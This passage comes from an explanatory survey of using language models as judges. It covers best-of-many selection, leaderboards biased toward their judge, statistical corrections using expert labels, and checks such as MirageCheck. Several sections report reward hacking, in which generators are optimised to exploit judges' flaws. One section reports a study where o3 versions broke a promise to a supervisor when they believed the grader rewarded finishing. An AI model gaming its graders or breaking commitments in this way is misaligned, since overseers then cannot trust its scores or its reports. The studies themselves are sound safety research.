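The scores provide evidence when the developer uses them to choose an answer. With six answers to choose from, they raise accuracy from 50% to 93%. That 93% already includes the evidence from the scores, so learning that the winner scored at least 9 raises the chance that it is correct only to 94%.

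She could instead stop at the first answer that scores 9 or more. If every question were like the one in the example, that answer would be right 98% of the time, however many attempts it took. But some questions are too hard for the generator. If all its answers to a question are wrong and each has a 2% chance of passing, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will pass. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this problem in programs checked by incomplete sets of tests. When they penalized accepting wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

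### Leaderboards that reward their own judge

A similar problem can affect a whole field if developers build the judge into the systems it evaluates. Search researchers have argued about this since they began using language models to judge which documents are relevant to a query. In 2024, at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, human assessors and a model judge called UMBRELA each ranked 75 systems. Upadhyay and colleagues found the two rankings very similar and concluded that the model could replace the human assessors.

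They measured the similarity with Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.89, so the rankings agreed on about 94% of pairs. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, objected that many of these pairs were easy to order because some systems were much worse than others. Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51, and the rankings disagreed on about 24% of pairs. Researchers who want to show that a new system improves on the best existing ones need a judge that ranks the best systems accurately.

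One system ranked fifth when UMBRELA judged the results and 28th when people did. A team from the University of Waterloo, where Clarke works, had built it to do well with a model judge by using another model's relevance judgments to order its results. But when the same team used a model judge to reorder a standard system's results, that system rose from ninth to fourth in the human ranking.

Clarke and Dietz then calculated what would have happened if every system had used UMBRELA's labels to reorder its results. The systems generally improved when judged by people. But when UMBRELA also judged the reordered results, its ranking of the systems matched the human ranking much less closely. Tau for the top 60 systems fell from about 0.85 to 0.63. For the top five it was −0.40, meaning the two rankings ordered seven of the ten pairs differently. On a scale where 1 means perfectly ordered results,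 UMBRELA gave twelve systems more than 0.95, while people gave the same systems between 0.68 and 0.72.

The inflated scores are clearer evidence of a problem than the disagreement about the top systems. After the reordering, those systems were so similar that people could barely separate them either, and the human assessors had covered only 27 queries. The simulation is also an extreme case, because it used the same labels to order the results and to score them.

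Laura Dietz's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes how such a problem could develop without anyone intending it. Researchers show that a judge agrees with people about the current systems. Developers then find that adding the judge, or something like it, improves their systems, and most of them add it. The earlier test no longer applies because it compared systems without the judge. The leaderboard increasingly measures how closely each system matches the judge, and the change can't be detected from the scores.

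She illustrates the circularity with BM25, a classic method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. If researchers defined the relevant documents as the 20 that BM25 ranks highest, BM25 would get a perfect score whether or not it was the best way to search.

Dietz thinks that using several judges, or judges from other companies, can't solve the problem, because developers can build those judges into their systems too. She argues that only human judgment stays outside the systems, so researchers should collect new human judgments of the current systems in every round.

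A system can sometimes predict what a judge will look for even when people wrote the criteria. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied reports that a model judge scored by checking for important facts. People had listed those facts without help from a model, but a system that drew up its own list guessed some of them, such as how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a particular plaintiff. Dietz and colleagues found that a system could get a nearly perfect score if it knew or could predict enough of the evaluation. New judgments of finished reports avoid this problem because the system can't use them while writing.

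People's judgments also have limits as a standard. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) points out that a system loses points for finding a relevant document that the assessors missed. A model judge has the same limitation, so neither kind of evaluation can recognise a system that is better than the source of its labels.

Some automatic evaluations may be more reliable than UMBRELA was. Li and colleagues tested DoGMaTiQ, which takes its list of important facts from source documents, against a system designed to exploit such evaluations. They report that DoGMaTiQ resisted exploitation when they combined this grounding with a model from a different family. Its rankings also agreed with human-based rankings almost as well for the systems they considered most important as for all systems. But this shows resistance to only one known system, and developers could adapt to DoGMaTiQ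 too.

### Training the generator on the judge's scores

When developers use the judge's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, training makes the generator more likely to produce outputs that exploit the judge's weaknesses, rather than leaving such outputs to chance.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how choosing or training answers to please a judge affects their quality. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a model with six billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller models to imitate its preferences, then used these as judges, either to choose the best of many answers or to train a generator. As they optimised harder against a small judge, the large model's score for the answers rose at first and then fell.

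For choosing the best of many answers, a simple formula described the large model's score:

score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the generator would normally write, and α and β depend on the judge. The score peaks when d = α/(2β). At twice that distance all the improvement is gone, and beyond it the answers are worse than at the start. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula after choosing among up to 1,000 answers per question, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. However, the large model that defined quality had errors of its own.

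Random errors alone can't explain why quality falls. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow a bell curve. Then, on average:

gain in quality = gain in score × (variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise))

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores four points above average is typically only two points better than average. The score exaggerates the improvement, but a higher score still indicates a better answer. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that another kind of error must have been involved. The best-of-many example contains this other kind of error, because the answers with the highest scores are bad.

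Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that provide rewards. They conclude that whether the generator can learn to exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. For example, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions while training a seven-billion-parameter model, and it still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the reversals. But when Egashira and colleagues made a checker reward any answer containing a particular word, accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate checker. Random errors can also be harmful, as another model in the study by Lv and colleagues collapsed when they reversed only 30% of the rewards.

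A false acceptance rate measured before training can be a poor guide to the rate during training, because the generator changes and the judge then faces answers unlike those in the test. *Checking the Checkers* notes that such tests may understate how often a generator produces errors it can exploit, but that nobody has measured this directly.

### Can a panel of judges prevent this?

If a flaw fools only one judge, averaging the scores of several judges makes it less likely to win. But a flaw that fools them all keeps its advantage. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculated how much protection a panel provides when a pipeline picks the highest-scoring of K answers. If the judges have no general tendency to score too high and extreme errors are very rare, the panel will on average overrate the chosen answer by at most

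√(2v ln K)

where v is the variance of the panel's average error. Going from 10 answers to 100 raises this limit by 41%. Nine judges with independent errors would lower it by two-thirds compared with one judge. If their errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's nine judges, who were worth about two independent votes, they would lower it by only a third. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would lower it by only 37%.

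Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If five judges all give an essay 9 out of 10, it may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 6 and every judge overrated it by three points. Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they don't share, so a developer needs some outside measure of quality to detect the shared ones.

One experiment used panels of up to five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. The answers came from a very small model that was right only about 3% of the time. The five judges' average score picked a right answer for 10% of the test problems, although about 37% of them had at least one right answer available. Compared with a single judge, the panel improved accuracy by about three percentage points and overrated its choices less. More elaborate ways of combining the scores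 did not clearly improve accuracy further. The mathematical limit doesn't cover a generator that keeps changing during training, so it may understate the problem in that case.

### When the generator learns what graders want

Besides learning one judge's weaknesses, a generator could learn to work out what any grader is likely to reward, and to do that even when its users or developers want something else. This is hard to detect, because whenever the grader rewards what people want, such a generator behaves the same as one that has learned to do what people want.

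*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents about what its grader rewards. In one experiment, one copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. If the two copies behave differently, the model's beliefs about the grader are affecting its behaviour, and the size of the difference shows how much more weight it gives to the grader than to the leadership.

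The researchers tested the copies on a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish without it. Højmark and colleagues give the results in the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
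|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late copy that expected a reward for honesty kept its promise 91% of the time, but it would usually have broken the promise if it had expected a reward for finishing. A developer who tested only that copy might wrongly conclude that it was honest. A good score from a grader is weak evidence of honesty if a model that merely follows graders would get the same score.

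The models OpenAI releases also go through safety training, so these figures don't show how often the released models behave this way. The trend extended beyond honesty to tests of harmless choices between coding styles, where later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers. Their preferences between other authorities changed much less.

### Telling better answers from better scores

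Using a judge's scores can still improve results. People preferred the search results that UMBRELA had reordered, and in the worked example six attempts were much better than one. But a developer can't measure the improvement with the same scores that produced it. She can instead use a different judge, which had no part in the selection or training, to score answers from before and after. The new judge's scores should rise if the answers really improved, and stay flat or fall if the generator only learned to exploit the first judge.

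*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small check of this kind. A developer's tool used Gemini 3 Flash both to train a model and to evaluate it, and the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. When GPT-5.4-mini scored new answers from the model before and after training, the average rose from 0.772 to 0.795. This gain is about 60% of the first, but that share is very uncertain with only 81 questions. The number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 with Gemini as the judge, but only from 25 to 26 with GPT-5.4-mini.

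Testing a generator on new questions with the same judge doesn't show whether it has learned to exploit that judge. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), scores rose on questions the generator had not seen in training, which is evidence that it did not just memorise answers. But the same judge scored the training questions and the new ones, so a generator that had learned to exploit it would have improved on both.

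Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked how a training judge's assessments differed from those of fresh judges throughout training. They trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, each with a list of criteria. A judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward depended on their number and importance. The researchers compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and used three frontier models from different companies as fresh judges.

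With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the fresh judges' score levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers examined the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. In medicine, all three fresh judges rejected 39% of these at the start of training and 65% at the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. Some of this rise could come from ordinary inconsistency in the training judge, which may sometimes switch from "not met" to "met" for no good reason. Such switches make up a larger share of the newly met criteria once real improvement slows. But the medical model's score on HealthBench, which was not used in its training, also peaked partway through and then lost a quarter of its gain.

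With the stronger judge, the fresh judges rejected between 15% and 28% of the newly met criteria, with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end. Much of the improvement was therefore real. Yet when Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong judges to compare whole answers without the list of criteria, the judges preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less concise and less accurate. A fresh judge that uses the same criteria can't detect flaws the criteria don't cover.

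A single comparison made after the optimisation is harder to interpret. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that writes English test questions for schools. A commercial model judge scored every question, and the pipeline added the judge's past corrections and examples of accepted and rejected questions to the generator's instructions. In the final run, 97.8% of 9,074 questions passed.

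Three judges from other companies then assessed 390 of the questions without access to the original verdicts. Adjusted for the share of questions that normally pass, their agreement with the original judge was only about 0.13 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges differed most on fill-in-the-blank questions. In a sample of 100, the original judge accepted 96%, GPT-5.1 accepted 87% and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 67%. GPT-5.1 and Gemini often rejected questions because they judged that the answer key left out acceptable answers. All three new judges agreed with the original judge that fill-in-the-blank was the weakest question type.

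These results don't show that the pipeline simply learned to please its judge, because the three fresh judges agreed with one another about as poorly, with kappas from 0.10 to 0.40, and used a different definition of an acceptable question. They also did not score questions from before the researchers tuned the pipeline, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement they would have confirmed. The 97.8% is the share of questions that passed one particular judge, as Chen and colleagues say.

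A fresh judge may also share some of the training judge's errors. If the fresh judge missed half of the flawed answers in the best-of-many example, it would approve 68% of the answers chosen from 100, though only 37% are right. A model that has learned to anticipate graders might also please a fresh judge. Outcomes are harder to influence in these ways. For the school questions, Chen and colleagues recommend having experts review a sample and then trying the questions on students.

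The developer can use a final check to measure quality only if she does not also use it to choose which model to release. If she trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that the fresh judge scores highest, that judge's score for the winner will tend to be too high.

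## Can human-checked labels correct a related judge's scores?

A developer can still use a judge that is too lenient with related models to measure how good those models are, as long as she knows how lenient it is. To find out, she needs reference labels, which are verdicts from outside the pipeline, such as experts' decisions on a sample of the generator's answers. She can't get this information from the judge. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows, for example, that a judge's comparisons between texts can't separate the quality of the texts from the judge's bias toward certain kinds of presentation.

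The answers that a judge passes include some right ones and some wrong ones:

observed pass rate = true accuracy × true acceptance rate + (1 − true accuracy) × false acceptance rate

Solving this for the true accuracy gives:

true accuracy = (observed pass rate − false acceptance rate) ÷ (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

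The hypothetical generator from earlier is right 70% of the time, and the related judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The judge therefore passes 81% of the answers. With the correct error rates, the formula recovers the true accuracy:

(0.81 − 0.60) ÷ (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.70

If the developer instead uses the 20% false acceptance rate that she measured on other models' mistakes, she gets:

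(0.81 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.87

This is further from the truth than the 81% she started with.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) describes a case where correcting judges' scores made a comparison between two models less accurate. Two judges assessed Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Fiedler then corrected both models' scores using error rates measured only on Qwen's answers, which put Gemma 33 and 22 points behind. The judges had accepted at least 97% of Qwen's right answers but only about 75% of Gemma's, so the correction treated many of Gemma's right answers as wrong. One of the judges was Gemma 4 31B, a relative of Gemma 3, so a related judge is not always more lenient.

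The formula also magnifies errors in the pass rate. With the related judge, the developer divides by 0.30, so an error of one percentage point in the pass rate becomes an error of more than three points in the estimate. The judge that shares all the generator's errors passes 90% of answers however accurate the generator is, so with that judge she would have to divide by zero.

Even a perfect correction applies only to the average. It doesn't show which of the accepted answers are wrong, so the developer's confidence in any one of them is still 78%.

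### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

If the developer has experts who can label answers, she could ignore the judge and use the share of answers the experts accept. With 200 labels, this estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the judge's verdicts to reduce that margin.

Suppose the related judge passes 81% of 10,000 answers. Experts label another 200 answers, chosen at random, and accept 71% of them. The judge passes 83% of the same 200, so its pass rate is 12 points too high on this sample. Subtracting 12 from 81 gives an estimated corrected pass rate of 69%.

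A refined version adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = experts' pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the sample)

The judge passed a larger share of the sample than of the other answers, which suggests that the sample contained slightly more right answers than usual. λ determines how far to lower the estimate to correct for this. Setting λ to 1 gives 69% again. The best value for this judge is about 0.4, which gives 70.2%. If a judge's verdicts had nothing to do with correctness, the best value would be 0, and the developer would use the experts' labels alone.

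When there are many verdicts, the share of labels this method saves equals the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' labels. The table shows the margins of error for the three hypothetical judges with 200 labels and unlimited verdicts.

| Judge | Experts' labels alone | Correction formula | Prediction-powered inference | The 200 labels are now worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
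| Unrelated | ±6.4 points | ±6.6 points | ±4.6 points | 385 labels |
| Related | ±6.4 points | ±17.0 points | ±5.9 points | 228 labels |
| Shares every error | ±6.4 points | No estimate | ±6.4 points | 200 labels |

The correction formula does badly here because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the share of answers that the experts accepted, which is what the developer wants to know. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that prediction-powered inference is the more precise of the two methods in large samples. Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge equally good at recognising right and wrong answers has to be correct at least 85% of the time for the formula to beat experts' labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies,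 was good enough.

The formula has an advantage when the developer deliberately has experts label, say, 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones to learn about both kinds of error. Prediction-powered inference would use this sample's 50% accuracy in estimating the generator's accuracy. The formula would not, so it still works if the judge's error rates are the same in the sample as elsewhere.

A judge can be useful even if it disagrees with people. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, point out that an automatic score can reduce the number of human labels needed even if it tends to be higher for worse translations, because the method can reverse the score. A judge whose verdicts are only weakly related to quality is a bigger problem. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a squared correlation of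 at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. The unrelated judge passes with 0.48, and the related judge fails with 0.12. Arawjo's software also does not calculate a correction from fewer than 15 human labels.

Without correction, collecting more verdicts can make a false conclusion look more certain, because the margin of error shrinks while the judge's bias stays the same. In Arawjo's simulations, high agreement between a judge and people did not prevent this. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement looked "almost perfect".

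### Using bounds on the judge's error rates

If the developer knows only roughly how often the judge makes mistakes, the formula gives a range for the generator's accuracy, and that range can be wide. Suppose she is sure the related judge accepts 90% of right answers, but knows only that it accepts between 50% and 70% of wrong ones. If it accepts 81% of all answers, the formula puts the generator's accuracy between 55% and 78%.

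*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines bounds on a judge's error rates with a small set of human labels. Within those bounds, the method looks for the accuracy and error rates that best explain both the labels and the judge's verdicts. This prevents a few unusual labels from producing an implausible estimate of the judge's reliability.

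The bounds could come from earlier experience with the judge, but Shen and colleagues calculate them from the same human labels. If experts had labelled 12 answers as wrong and the judge had accepted seven of them, the bounds on its false acceptance rate would be about 42% and 72%. This is a 75% interval, so the true rate will quite often lie outside it. When it does, the result can be biased, and extra verdicts from the judge won't remove that bias.

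The labels are used twice, once to set the bounds and once to find the best estimate within them. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical analysis does not cover this reuse. In their experiments, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as prediction-powered inference. The reduction reached about 30% when they also estimated error rates separately for answers on which the judge was more or less confident. As with the urn and the dented car, reusing the data seems to do little harm, though here the evidence comes from experiments instead of a proof.

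### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human-checked labels needed by more than half. A developer who would need 1,000 labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one, no matter how many of the judge's verdicts she collects.

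A judge that is no more accurate than the generator helps little because it is correct no more often than a judge that approves everything. If the generator is right 90% of the time, approving every output is also correct 90% of the time but provides no information.

A related judge can still provide some information. Suppose the generator answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers but also 100 right ones. The judge is correct 90% of the time, but only half of its rejections are justified. Using its verdicts would reduce the number of human labels needed by 44%. If the generator were more accurate and the judge still rejected every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones, the reduction would approach one half but never reach it.

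The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Experts and the judge mark each answer as simply right or wrong, and the judge is correct at least half the time.
- Experts label a random sample of the answers.
- The correction has no bias on average and does not use the content of individual questions.
- The judge's verdicts match the experts' labels no more often than the generator's answers are right.

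The last assumption fits tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. If checking is much easier, as with a completed Sudoku grid, the judge can be far more accurate than the generator and reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. Dorner and colleagues also extended the result to judges that give a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer, though only for prediction-powered inference. There, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the generator could make each label as useful as up to four labels without the judge.

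They tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by using one model's answers to grade another's. With yes-or-no verdicts, savings exceeded one half only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Savings were often well below the limit, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it evaluated. The models are now old, but the proof does not depend on which models are used.

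The limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no better model to judge them. The developer can use an older model, a competitor of similar ability or the new model itself. Using the new model can be the worst choice. If it always gives the same answers, it will get a perfect score against its own answer key whether or not those answers are correct, so its scores don't reduce the number of human-checked labels needed.

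Without correction, a judge can rank models more accurate than itself in the wrong order. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and its answers serve as the answer key. A model that gets the same 80 right and five more disagrees with the key on those five, so it scores 95. A model that gets the same 80 right and 15 more is better but scores only 85.

High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If a generator is right 95% of the time and a judge approves 95% of its answers at random, the judge's verdicts will be correct about 90% of the time, and its pass rate will match the generator's accuracy. But its verdicts are unrelated to which answers are right, so people would have to label as many answers as they would without the judge.

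### When a model writes the reference labels

Because experts are expensive, developers sometimes have a model write the reference labels too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a benchmark of 54 software directories for testing judges of code quality. Senior engineers scored 15 of them and settled disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, on a 1-to-5 scale, and had it score the other 39. So for most of the directories, the benchmark measures how well a judge agrees with another model.

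The figure of 0.3 may also be optimistic, because it describes the directories used for tuning. The model's scores for the other 39 could be further from what the engineers would have given. Wahi acknowledges that the paper argues against using a model this way, and says that the alternative was to have no benchmark.

The correction formula can give the wrong accuracy when the labels come from a model that shares the judge's errors. Suppose the developer uses a model to label the hypothetical generator's 1,000 answers. It labels all 700 right answers correctly but also labels 150 of the 300 wrong ones as right, and the related judge accepts the same 150. Only 150 answers now count as wrong, and the judge accepts 30 of them. Its false acceptance rate appears to be 20% instead of 60%, and the corrected accuracy is 85% instead of 70%, because the formula adjusts the judge's verdicts to match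 the faulty labels.

The developer can avoid this by treating the model-made labels as verdicts and having experts label a random sample of the same answers. On Wahi's benchmark, the 15 directories that the engineers scored would not be enough, because the model has already been fitted to them. Researchers can also report which results depend on a model's labels. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), which studies what judges need to see, used a small model to decide whether a judge's complaint pointed to the right passage. It pairs every claim that depends on those decisions with one that does not, and advises readers to rely on the claims that do not.

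Human labels need checking as well. In another part of Wahi's project, contract reviewers made the original decisions, but the software that loaded those decisions reversed some of them. Wahi reports that a corrupted label led an automatic optimiser to delete correct rules from a model's instructions.

### When the labels go out of date

If the developer replaces the judge but keeps the generator, she needs no new labels, as Fiedler points out. She can run the new judge on the answers that experts have already labelled.

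Replacing the generator takes more labeling. Prediction-powered inference needs labels for the new generator's answers. The correction formula can reuse the old error rates, but only if the judge makes mistakes equally often on both generators' answers, which was not true of Gemma and Qwen. To check this, the developer has to label some of the new answers, so she saves less labeling. The same applies if she trains the generator on the judge's scores.

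Labels stay useful longer when they record the correct answer to a question rather than a rating of one model's answer. If experts determine that the answer to a problem is 42, the developer can use that to grade any future generator. But an expert's rating of a particular essay as good or bad can't be used to grade the next model's essay.

Error rates can also vary within a single set of answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used a model to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. The researchers estimated the model's error rates from 164 labelled pairs and applied the formula to 65,704 pairs, assuming the rates were the same throughout. When the thing being counted is rare, a few labels can greatly change the corrected result. The model had wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar.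 If it called 5% of a large group similar, the formula would lower this to 2.2%, but with one more mistake among the 94, the formula would lower it to 0.9%.

### When experts disagree

Lee and colleagues assume that experts agree or have a fixed way to settle disagreements, but experts often disagree. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

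Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and two experts who label answers separately agree on 80% of them. If their mistakes are independent and they are equally likely to misjudge right and wrong answers, each is wrong about 11% of the time. If 70% of answers are right, a developer who used one expert's labels to correct the related judge would estimate the generator's accuracy at about 65%, which is the share of answers the expert would accept. She could apply the formula again to correct for the expert's mistakes, but she would first need to measure them against something more reliable than the expert.

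Some tasks, such as judging whether a story is moving or advice is tactful, may have no right answer. A single consensus label doesn't show the developer how close the decision was. She can instead have several experts label each answer and estimate the share who would accept it. If the experts split evenly on an answer, a judge's approval can at most help predict how people would vote.

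## Which checks add evidence that the generator did not have?

A developer can use reference labels to measure how strongly a judge's approval supports an answer, but the labels don't make that approval stronger evidence. If approval raises her confidence in an answer only from 70% to 78%, she needs a better check. She could look for a judge that makes different mistakes from the generator. She could also change what the judge can observe or compute, which can strengthen a check even if the same model carries it out.

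### Getting a new observation from the same model

Hiding the proposed answer from the medical models, having them solve the problem again and comparing the results was a worse check than asking them to judge the answer directly. The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers when they could see them, but about 90% when they solved the problem again, because they usually made the same mistake twice. When Jin and colleagues tried this on answers they knew to be wrong, the new answer repeated the original error, or was compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. (The 76% given earlier leaves out answers that a second round of scoring counted as right.)

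Marking the relevant part of the image for the models didn't solve the problem either. It reduced the rate at which they accepted wrong answers by 8 percentage points, but it also reduced the rate at which they accepted right ones by 6 points.

In another experiment, small models judged claims about whether the centre of a box was in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. They gave correct verdicts in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when the prompt included the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when it included the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant. So extra information helped only when it could distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, and even then the models often failed to use it.

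Jin and colleagues designed a procedure called MirageCheck to obtain that kind of information. It rechecks answers a model has already accepted, using the same model in new sessions. Suppose the accepted answer is that a chest image shows fluid around the left lung. The model answers the question again without seeing this answer, and now says the fluid is around the right lung. In the Contrast step, the model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would tell them apart, such as which side of the chest the fluid is on. In the Measure step, it sees the image and this question but neither answer, and records what it finds. In the Bind step, it sees that record and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer the record supports. The original answer remains accepted only if the model picks it.

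The rival answer therefore determines what to look for but doesn't count as a vote. SGV, the strongest competing method that hid the answer, asked the model to describe the image before it saw the proposed answer. MirageCheck accepted 14.6 percentage points fewer wrong answers than SGV. The table shows what the published averages for each model imply.

| Check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Confidence after approval, starting from 50% |
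|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the answer directly | 81% | 71% | 53% |
| SGV | 74% | 59% | 55% |
| MirageCheck | 64% | 45% | 59% |

The paper's per-dataset averages imply a larger reduction, about 19 points. With either set of figures, approval is better evidence than before but still weak.

MirageCheck also rejects more right answers, so Jin and colleagues tested whether strictness alone explained the gain. On one dataset, they withdrew the same number of acceptances at random. The average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected was then 55%, compared with 64% for MirageCheck. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain either. MirageCheck needs about nine requests per answer. In a smaller comparison, a majority vote of nine ordinary verdicts accepted 76% of wrong answers, while MirageCheck accepted 56%.

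MirageCheck's approval is stronger evidence than an ordinary self-check's, even though both use the same model and the same image. Any objection to reusing the model or image therefore applies equally to both checks. MirageCheck is still limited by how well the model can interpret the image. If the model can't tell fluid from a shadow, it will record the wrong observation even when both answers are hidden. On MedXpert-QA, the dataset with the hardest questions for these judges, MirageCheck was barely better than chance.

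### Running a program

Running a program produces a result that doesn't depend on what a model expected. If a model answers that 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13, a computer can multiply the numbers, and wrong factors will give a different product. The check works even if the model that proposed the factors also wrote the line of code that multiplies them.

Most programs are harder to test, because someone has to choose the inputs and decide what the outputs should be. When a model writes its own tests, as the agents described earlier did, the tests may reflect the same misunderstanding of the task as the program. For example, if the model misreads a request for prices including tax as a request for prices before tax, its tests will probably check for the wrong prices too.

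Suppose 30% of a generator's faulty programs come from misunderstandings of this kind, which its own tests never reveal, and the tests catch 90% of the other faults. The false acceptance rate is then 30% + 70% × 10%, or 37%. More tests of the same kind could lower the rate towards 30% but not below it. Even if every correct program passed, the likelihood ratio of a pass could not exceed 3.3. A single test written by the user could reveal the misunderstanding.

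*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* compares feedback from software with feedback from a judge. Two small open models answered requests whose requirements software could check, then revised their answers. They met 84% of the requirements before revising, 70% after feedback from a judge that saw the answer but not the request, 87% after a plain instruction to revise with no feedback, and 90% after the software listed exactly which requirements they had failed.

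Judges in real pipelines usually see the user's request, so the researchers also tried showing the judge the request without the requirements. This did almost as much damage. In a related run, a judge that saw every requirement raised the share of requirements met by about five percentage points.

The researchers used software to score the revisions too, so that a judge's mistakes could not pass for improvements.

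### Comparing an answer with its sources

In an example from the same study, someone asked what a second-floor extension to a house usually costs. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to determine the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge could also see the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

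The assistant had retrieved these passages itself, so the generator already had the evidence and misread it. The judge could catch the mistake by comparing the reply with the passages. If the passages had been out of date, the comparison would not have revealed that.

The researchers then had three judges assess 1,100 claims that people had labelled supported or unsupported by a document. They scored each judge by averaging the share of unsupported claims it flagged and the share of supported claims it did not flag, so guessing would score about 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but without the document it scored lower than the cheapest did with it. For a judge equally good at both kinds of claim, a rise from 58% to 78% would increase the likelihood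 ratio of an approval from about 1.4 to 3.5.

The checker can be much smaller than a large language model. A small model that only tests whether one statement follows from another found 93% of the errors in answers based on retrieved passages. A large language model with the same passages found 92% and raised more false alarms. But the small model performed close to chance on summaries, which often paraphrase their source.

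A judge needs the right document, though. With a passage from a different question, the judge found more of the real errors than it did with no passage, but only because it reported more errors overall, real or not. It raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 without a passage and 7.5 with the right one.

Even a correct reference answer can mislead a judge. On news summaries, the judge scored 77% with the original article and 62% when it also had a good summary written by a person. Two good summaries can include different facts, but the judge tended to treat a fact missing from the reference as an error. On questions with a single right answer, the reference raised the score from 65% to 92%.

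Sources can show whether a fact is true, but not whether it is important enough to include in a report. This may explain what happened when Li and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama to make two versions of the list of facts that DoGMaTiQ uses to score reports, both drawn from source documents. Ten of the systems being evaluated had Llama make its own list of facts before writing a report.

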